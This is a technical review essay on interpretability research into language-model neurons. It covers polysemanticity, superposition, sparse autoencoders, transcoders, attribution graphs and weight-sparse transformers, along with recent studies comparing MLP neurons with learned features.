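In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated "neuron 221" suggested a clear but different meaning for it in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about what a song means. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

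They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction looked just as meaningful as a neuron. This seems to be because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be near one another and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset brings a new pattern. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

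However, these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final residual stream vector, not MLP neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a random direction should do about as well as a coordinate. The result is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons as a unit of study, but good evidence against trusting a list of top examples from a single dataset. The same doubt applies to the patterns that Geva and colleagues found in MLP neurons in 2020, because all their texts came from Wikipedia.

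Some of the patterns Bolukbasi and colleagues found were consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets. By chance, a pair would show such a trend in any given dataset about 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never.

### Descriptions written by other models

Nobody can read top examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 do it for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

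1. GPT-4 reads passages that list the neuron's activation on every token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A model that sees only this explanation predicts the activation on every token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

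A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. A little over 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Low scores could mean that GPT-4 explained the neurons badly or that the neurons have no short explanation. Both seem to be partly true. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and stronger explainer models did better than weaker ones, so some low scores came from poor explanations. But scores also rose when the researchers trained the model being explained with a different activation function, so the scores also depend on the neurons.

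An incorrect explanation can also get a high score. Suppose GPT-4 explains the "in New York" neuron as "the word 'York'". If the real activations on four tokens are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the second token is the "York" in "the Duke of York", then the predicted activations are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the explanation scores 0.58. Without that second token, it scores a perfect 1. The test detects that an explanation is too broad only if the passages include the exceptions. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, makes the same criticism of the method.

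*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the GPT-4 explanations in two stricter ways. The first checked whether a neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. The second intervened on the neuron to test whether the model uses it to represent that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

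A year later, the descriptions had improved. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes every neuron in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to describe neurons, rather than using one as large as GPT-4. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

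This made it practical to search a whole model for particular kinds of neurons, such as those that respond to legal language. It did not show how many neurons have a single clear meaning, since human experts may also describe confusing neurons poorly.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Researchers can also find meaningful neurons without relying on anyone's descriptions, by looking for neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting weights. If a neuron's role is an accident of its starting weights, a second model shouldn't have a matching neuron. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four different vision networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

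In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) systematically compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others. With so many candidates, some neurons would match fairly well by chance. As a baseline, they used the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together, which destroys the neurons' own axes. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

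"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" (2024) found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models trained from different random seeds. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families, such as neurons for a particular token, position in the text or topic. Some had recognisable functions, including the prediction, suppression and entropy neurons in the last layers. Others switched off attention heads by making them attend to the first token.

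The axes clearly matter for these neurons, because separate training runs produced matching neurons. The other 95% or more are harder to judge, because two models could represent the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. In that case, no single neuron in one model would match a single neuron in the other.

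## Neurons with several meanings, and the learned features meant to replace them, 2021 to 2025

A neuron with no counterpart in other models may still be useful as part of a group. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

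Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to find out how common this is. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. The researchers probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 features.

One set of features was 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different separately. For each compound, the researchers found neurons that responded to the pair but not to either word in other combinations. When they tested these neurons on a wider range of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they were not dedicated to the compounds as they had first appeared. One neuron that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven", and most of the examples that activated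 it most strongly in 10 billion tokens were the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Several neurons that each respond to many phrases can together identify a single phrase. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "New York" and on a hundred other phrases, but no other phrase activates all three. Their activations sum to 3 for "New York" and at most 2 for anything else, so a later neuron that adds them with a bias of −2.5 would respond only to "New York". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed, although each neuron alone was often more active on something else.

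Other neurons seemed to have a single meaning, mostly ones in the middle layers that respond to the kind of text. One was active on "return" only in code written in Go. Ablating a single French-language neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove that a neuron has just one meaning, because it might also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample.

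A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even if none of them is polysemantic. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for each of the three properties, so the probe would need all three.

### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore store extra features if it can tolerate some overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to show when this pays off. It compresses $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover them:

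$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Written out, the recovered value of that feature is

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from other features. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, weighted by the feature's importance.

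Without the ReLU, the model stores only the $m$ most important features, at right angles to one another. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on sparsity, meaning how often each feature is absent. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features and two dimensions, it stored two features if the features were usually active, four if each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged in a pentagon, if each was absent 90% of the time.

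The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Take five vectors of length 1, each 72° from the next. The dot product of two neighbours is 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour. If every active feature has the value 1, the model recovers these values:

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
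|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold removes all the interference but also makes that feature's reading somewhat low. Trained models make up for this by lengthening the vectors. With two non-neighbours active, the model misses both and gives a positive output for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. Each active feature gets $1 - 0.81 - 0.31 = -0.12$, which ReLU turns into 0, while feature 2 gets $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$.

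So the arrangement works only if few features are active at once. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of cases. If each is active half the time, this happens in 81% of cases, and the model does better by storing two features properly.

The best arrangement of features changes abruptly as their sparsity or importance changes. With two features and one dimension, the model either represents only one of them or stores both in opposite directions. Storing both causes little error when only one is active, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. For the same reason, the toy models tend to give opposite directions to features that never occur together, and perpendicular directions to features that often do. Features for compound words suit opposite directions well, since a token can't be the end of both "social security" and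 "prime factors".

Training can produce superposition in the toy model, but the model's features are artificial, and Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues found some indirect evidence of superposition in the Pythia models. In theory, neurons that detect many rare features should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and such neurons were concentrated in the first quarter of the layers. An MLP may have room for many such features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a proof that an MLP of width $d$ can compute with up to about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

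### Softmax linear units: an attempt to design superposition away

If superposition makes neurons hard to understand, one response is to build models without it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(z) = z \times \text{softmax}(z)$$

The function barely changes inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to four neurons, but it reduces inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 0.25 each. It therefore preserves a feature that has its own neuron and shrinks one that is spread over many neurons.

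On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, as would be expected if ordinary models rely on superposition. Adding a normalisation step after the activation function restored the performance. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each neuron most, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons that met this threshold rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

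The extra normalisation probably allowed superposition to return. It rescales the whole vector, so features that SoLU has shrunk can regain their size when no stronger feature is present. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, but far more of its weak activations were on unrelated text after normalisation than before. The test had covered only strong activations, and the team later said it was more pessimistic about that measure.

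Bricken and colleagues then found a deeper problem. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token:

- If the neuron responds only to A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
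- If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Next-token prediction therefore rewards the neuron for having two meanings. This also means that superposition can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and search for the directions in which it stores its features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes a vector of activations $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, often called a dictionary:

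$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each item on the list is a learned feature. It has an input direction $e_i$, a threshold set by $c_i$ and an output direction $d_i$ of length 1. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second keeps most activations at zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

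The pentagon shows why the second term matters. A vector along direction 1 could come from feature 1 with a value of 1, or from its two neighbours with values of 1.62 each. The copy is perfect either way, but the penalty is 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so training favours using feature 1 alone. Training finds the right features only if the model's features are sparse.

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 learned features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096. Its learned features include one for DNA sequences, one for Hebrew and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. No neuron corresponds to the Hebrew feature, and the closest neuron has a correlation of only 0.1 with it.

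To compare typical learned features and neurons, one of the researchers scored a mix of 162 without knowing which were which. The scorer looked at examples from the full range of each unit's activations, not just the strongest. A score above 8 meant that the unit was fairly easy to interpret. The median learned feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, and the scorer could not form a hypothesis about what it represented.

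Learned features also scored higher than neurons on two other tests, but by smaller margins. In the first, Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to guess which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. For the second test, the researchers trained another transformer from different random weights, with its own autoencoder. A typical learned feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

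This is good evidence that learned features were easier to understand than neurons in that model. It leaves the question open for larger models with gated neurons, where Arora and colleagues later found that neurons were as sparse a basis as learned features. The earlier result encouraged researchers to scale up the method, and Anthropic reported as many as 34 million learned features for Claude 3 Sonnet.

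### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model. It doesn't describe how the next MLP turns one set of features into another, because that still happens in the original neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i) \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = \Big\|\text{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

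A transcoder is a wider MLP whose neurons are rarely active. Researchers who have a transcoder for every layer can trace how learned features affect one another without going through the original neurons.

Similar learned features often appear in several layers in a row, which clutters the result. Anthropic therefore introduced cross-layer transcoders. A learned feature in layer $l$ still reads the stream only there, but it can write to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

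$$\hat{y}_k = b_k + \sum_{l \le k} \sum_i f_i^{\,l}\, d_i^{\,l \to k}$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $k$. Training adjusts all layers together to minimize the sum of their prediction errors plus a penalty that grows with each learned feature's activation and with the combined length of its output directions.

Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 use these transcoders to explain one prediction at a time:

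1. Run the original model on a prompt, and record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, holding the recorded values fixed. Add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong as separate error terms, so that the output matches the original.
3. Draw a node for every active learned feature, input token, error term and likely next token.
4. Connect the nodes. Because everything between two learned features is now linear, the strength of each connection is the first one's activation times a fixed weight.
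5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the prediction.

For connections that lead to a logit, this is direct logit attribution with learned features in place of neurons.

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information came from "New" but not why the head attended to it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that the weights between learned features are noisy across all texts, so researchers have to make a new graph for each prompt. They credit later work with some progress on explaining the attention patterns.

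### Objections to learned features

Learned features can explain only the part of the activations that they reproduce. In Bricken and colleagues' main example, replacing the neuron activations with the autoencoder's copy lost 21% of what the MLP contributes to prediction. The largest autoencoder, with 32 times as many learned features, still lost 5.5%. The penalty causes some of the error. If a single feature has a true value of 1, the $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $1 - \lambda/2$, so the copy is always slightly too small.

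Bricken and colleagues accept that the learned features explain the model only partly. But they point out that ablating a feature lowers the probability of the tokens one would expect, and that holding it at a high value makes the model write the corresponding kind of text. The partial explanation therefore seems to describe something real in the model.

A more basic objection is that the list of learned features depends on how many the researcher chooses to include. With 512 features there was one for base64, with 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. If the model has a definite set of features, at most one of these lists can be right. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical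 units of analysis*.

Bricken and colleagues see this feature splitting as more like a change in the level of detail, with a short list summarising groups of similar features that a longer list separates. The three base64 features support this view. One responded mainly to letters and one to digits. The third made no sense until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a real distinction that nobody had been looking for.

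In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a learned feature for a general concept stays off for some examples of that concept because a more specific feature covers them. Suppose a model stores "this is a city" along one direction and "this is York" along another at right angles to it, each with a value of 1. Describing the token "York" accurately takes two active features, with a sparsity penalty of 2. But a single learned feature along the sum of the two directions reproduces the same vector with a penalty of only 1.41. The "city" feature then stays off at "York" while still responding to Paris and Madrid. A researcher who used it to detect cities would miss York, although the model represents York as a city. Because the sparsity penalty causes this error, learning more features doesn't necessarily fix it.

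The learned features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,072 learned features on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B, varying only the starting weights. Only about 30% of the learned features were shared between runs. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that poor matches may come from runs splitting the same features in different ways. Even if this partly explains the result, one run doesn't give a reliable list of the MLP's features.

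Another worry is that the method finds patterns in the text instead of in the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the weights of their transformer and training an autoencoder on the result. This autoencoder learned many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated explanation scores were about as high for transformers with random weights as for trained ones. The two results are compatible if the scores are high mainly for simple patterns. Bricken and colleagues also point out that their original autoencoder was trained without any information about how the model uses its activations afterwards, so when a base64 feature raises the probability of base64 text, that effect has to come from the model.

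Finally, learned features have not been much better than simple probes for practical tasks. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on many classification problems, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for learned features. A small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello allows a more precise test, because researchers know what it should represent and ordinary probes can read the state of the board from it. In one study, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.

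The usual reply is that a probe requires labelled examples of something the researcher already suspects, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues draw the same contrast. I find this a convincing reason to use learned features to generate hypotheses, but not to treat them as the model's own variables.

### When a transcoder takes a shortcut

Another problem is that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly without computing it the way the MLP does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built model of two MLP layers. The model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and determines whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs, and one neuron in the second layer checks whether both pairs differ.

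A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. The first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph made from this transcoder would show one step instead of the model's two.

The penalty encourages such shortcuts. If a learned feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, one in each layer, would give a total penalty of 4. Once a feature is active, using it in place of separate features in later layers therefore adds less to the penalty.

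The same pattern appeared in real models, though the evidence is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders confined to one layer each showed no such imbalance. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions came from the first two layers, whereas all layers contributed about equally with single-layer transcoders.

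One commenter asked whether this matters, since a single layer can solve the toy problem just as well. The authors replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved it. The difference could matter in practice if, for example, someone uses a graph to check whether a model calculates an answer or has memorised it.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went back to changing the model itself, this time by forcing most of its weights to be exactly zero. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They limited activations less strictly, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

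In a transformer whose weights are mostly zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many neurons uses up scarce connections. The restriction also makes the stream's axes meaningful, unlike those of an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would fill the weight matrices with nonzero values.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when every other component was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

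One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and single coordinates of the stream or of attention vectors) and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
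3. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, and copies this to the last position.
4. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for "open bracket" over all earlier tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. For the same number of open brackets, the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. The model should therefore make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even with all its components in place. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. I consider this the strongest evidence in the study, because the error follows from the circuit and the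 researchers had not used it to find the circuit.

The method is impractical for large models because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Some neurons still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. In a LessWrong summary, Leo Gao says the main aim is a fully understood model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

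Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second example, about colons in code, worked less well.

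Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits that were not really there. For a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

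In another test, on a type of prompt not used in the search, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits nearly always chose the wrong one. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model. Drori set the removed components to zero rather than their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori blames the search method for these problems and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

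Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule describing where in the text this changed the predictions. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this reliably undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

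| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (ordinary) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, although the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Some of these weights affect the predictions so little that there may be nothing to describe.

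## Neurons tested against learned features, 2025 to 2026

For years, few researchers directly compared neurons with learned features. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits had left out MLP activations as a baseline, so it was unclear how much the learned features added. Several teams have made the comparison since October 2025.

### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

SAEBench is a set of automated tests for judging sparse autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran it on MLP neurons too, treating each neuron's activation as if it came from a learned feature. They tried the neurons as they are, and again with all but the ten largest activations in the layer set to zero. As a baseline, they also tested neurons with random weights. The table shows four of the tests for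 a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, where "unit" means a neuron or a learned feature:

| Test | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a unit's activity from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a property of the text | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
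| Separating two correlated properties | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are about as interpretable as learned features, because the differences between them are mostly smaller than the variation between layers and test settings. The results for random weights, in the last column, weaken that conclusion. Random weights get a nearly perfect absorption score, so the neurons' perfect score is only weak evidence that they are interpretable. Random weights also score better than the top ten neurons on the second test.

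The other two tests are more informative, and the autoencoder beats the neurons on both. Its lead on the first nearly disappears when only the ten largest activations count. It scores about four times as high as the neurons on the second, though Ye and colleagues warn that this test is very unstable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons do no better than random weights on this second test.

One of the researchers also looked at the strongest examples for 200 units without knowing where each came from. They found a pattern for 27 of 50 transcoder features, 15 of 50 autoencoder features and 14 of 50 neurons. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from shallow patterns, such as a single word. All three had about as many units for broader concepts (8 to 11). This is only a rough check, with one annotator and small samples, but the gap is far smaller than the one Bricken and colleagues found in their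 one-layer transformer.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons responsible for this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much each contributes to the logit difference between the two verb forms, and kept the top $k$ as the circuit.

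They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs for faithfulness (the share of the logit difference that the circuit preserves on its own, ideally 1) and completeness (the share that remains without the circuit, ideally 0).

Earlier comparisons of this kind had favoured learned features. Arora and colleagues made two changes that closed the gap.

The first change was to measure neurons before the MLP's output matrix. Earlier work had used the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector as its "neurons". Each of those entries is a mix of all 14,336 activations and a coordinate of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar quality.

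The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's contribution. Ablating neurons one at a time would take 458,752 runs for every sentence. The usual shortcut, integrated gradients, moves the activations in small steps from their values in one sentence of the pair to their values in the other, and averages the gradients along the way. This takes several backward passes (ten in their tests), and the results are noisy in deep models. Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one:

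1. Run the model on the original sentence. Record the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the value of $\sigma(g)$ in every gated neuron.
2. Treat these numbers as constants when calculating gradients. SiLU, for example, becomes the gate reading $g$ times a fixed number.
3. The two readings of a gated neuron still multiply each other, so halve any gradient that passes back through this product.
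4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations in the two sentences, $a$ and $a'$, where $m$ is the logit difference:

$$\text{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

5. Average the scores over all the training pairs.

The halving in step 3 prevents double counting. If a neuron's gate reading is 3 and its up reading is 2, its activation is 5.7. Multiplying either reading by its gradient also gives 5.7. Without the halving, their combined attribution would be 11.4, and the error would double again at every gated MLP along the path.

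Arora and colleagues used these estimates only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is less than 0.05% of the total, even though a neuron that matters at two tokens is counted twice. Circuits of autoencoder features needed about as many units. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

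Some neurons in the circuit have an obvious role. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and several in the last layers are active at "cars" and favour a singular or plural verb. Others have a less clear role, including one whose automatic description mentions production processes in the chemical industry. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. The circuit is also only part of the mechanism, because the test leaves the attention heads working as usual.

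### Do the same neurons recur from one example to the next?

A circuit averaged over many sentences could hide large differences between them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. Units that appeared in at least half of the examples made up 78–89% of a typical example's circuit when the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, depending on the attribution method, but only about 4% when they were single neurons.

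But the neuron circuits were much more specific to their task than circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. Ablating the neurons that recur in one task hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. With whole heads and MLPs, it made little difference which task's components were ablated, because most tasks use the same MLPs.

The low figure for neurons may partly reflect the size of the circuits. Li and Subramani's main results use the top 10% of neurons (23,000 to 35,000), and their smallest circuits still have over 2,000. Many neurons in such a large set contribute very little, so small differences between examples could easily change which ones are included. These results would be compatible with a stable core of 200 neurons.

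More worryingly, the choice of method strongly affects which neurons are selected. Of all the neurons that RelP or a form of integrated gradients selected for a task, only 16% were selected by both. Preliminary tests suggest that circuits of learned features have the same problems.

### Learned features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the features transcoders learn are copies of single neurons. They count a feature as a copy if its input direction matches the sum or difference of a neuron's up and gate directions, and its output direction matches the same neuron's output weights. Two directions match if their cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, is at least 0.6 or 0.7. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

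Copies are a minority of the learned features but are active much more often than the rest. With a cut-off of 0.6, they made up 38–83% of all activity about two-thirds of the way through the models. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, they made up 14–59%, averaged over the second half of the layers. This share was above half for seven of the 13 transcoders, including most of those for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 but none for Llama or Gemma 2.

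Copies also recur more reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different random starting weights, and looked for learned features that appear in both:

| Learned features in the transcoder | Recur in the second run | Recur and copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
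| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. The widest transcoder found only 22,000, compared with the MLP's 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice, once for each sign.

This depends on how the transcoder is trained, though. The ones in the table keep a fixed number of learned features active for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a type called JumpReLU, in which each learned feature has its own threshold. At a width of 262,000, it had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 copied a neuron. They write in the abstract that only copies have a stable counterpart in the MLP, but the other features, at least 54,000 of them, don't fit that claim. These features could be real structure that single neurons don't capture, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave them to future work.

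The starting weights explain part of the difference. In the first type of transcoder, learned features that don't copy a neuron often stay close to their random starting direction, with a median cosine similarity to it of 0.48. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active ones move far from theirs.

A third comparison concerns the MLP's local behaviour, meaning how its output responds to a small change in its input. The matrix of all these responses is called the Jacobian. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active learned features, with input directions $e_i$ and output directions $d_i$:

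$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

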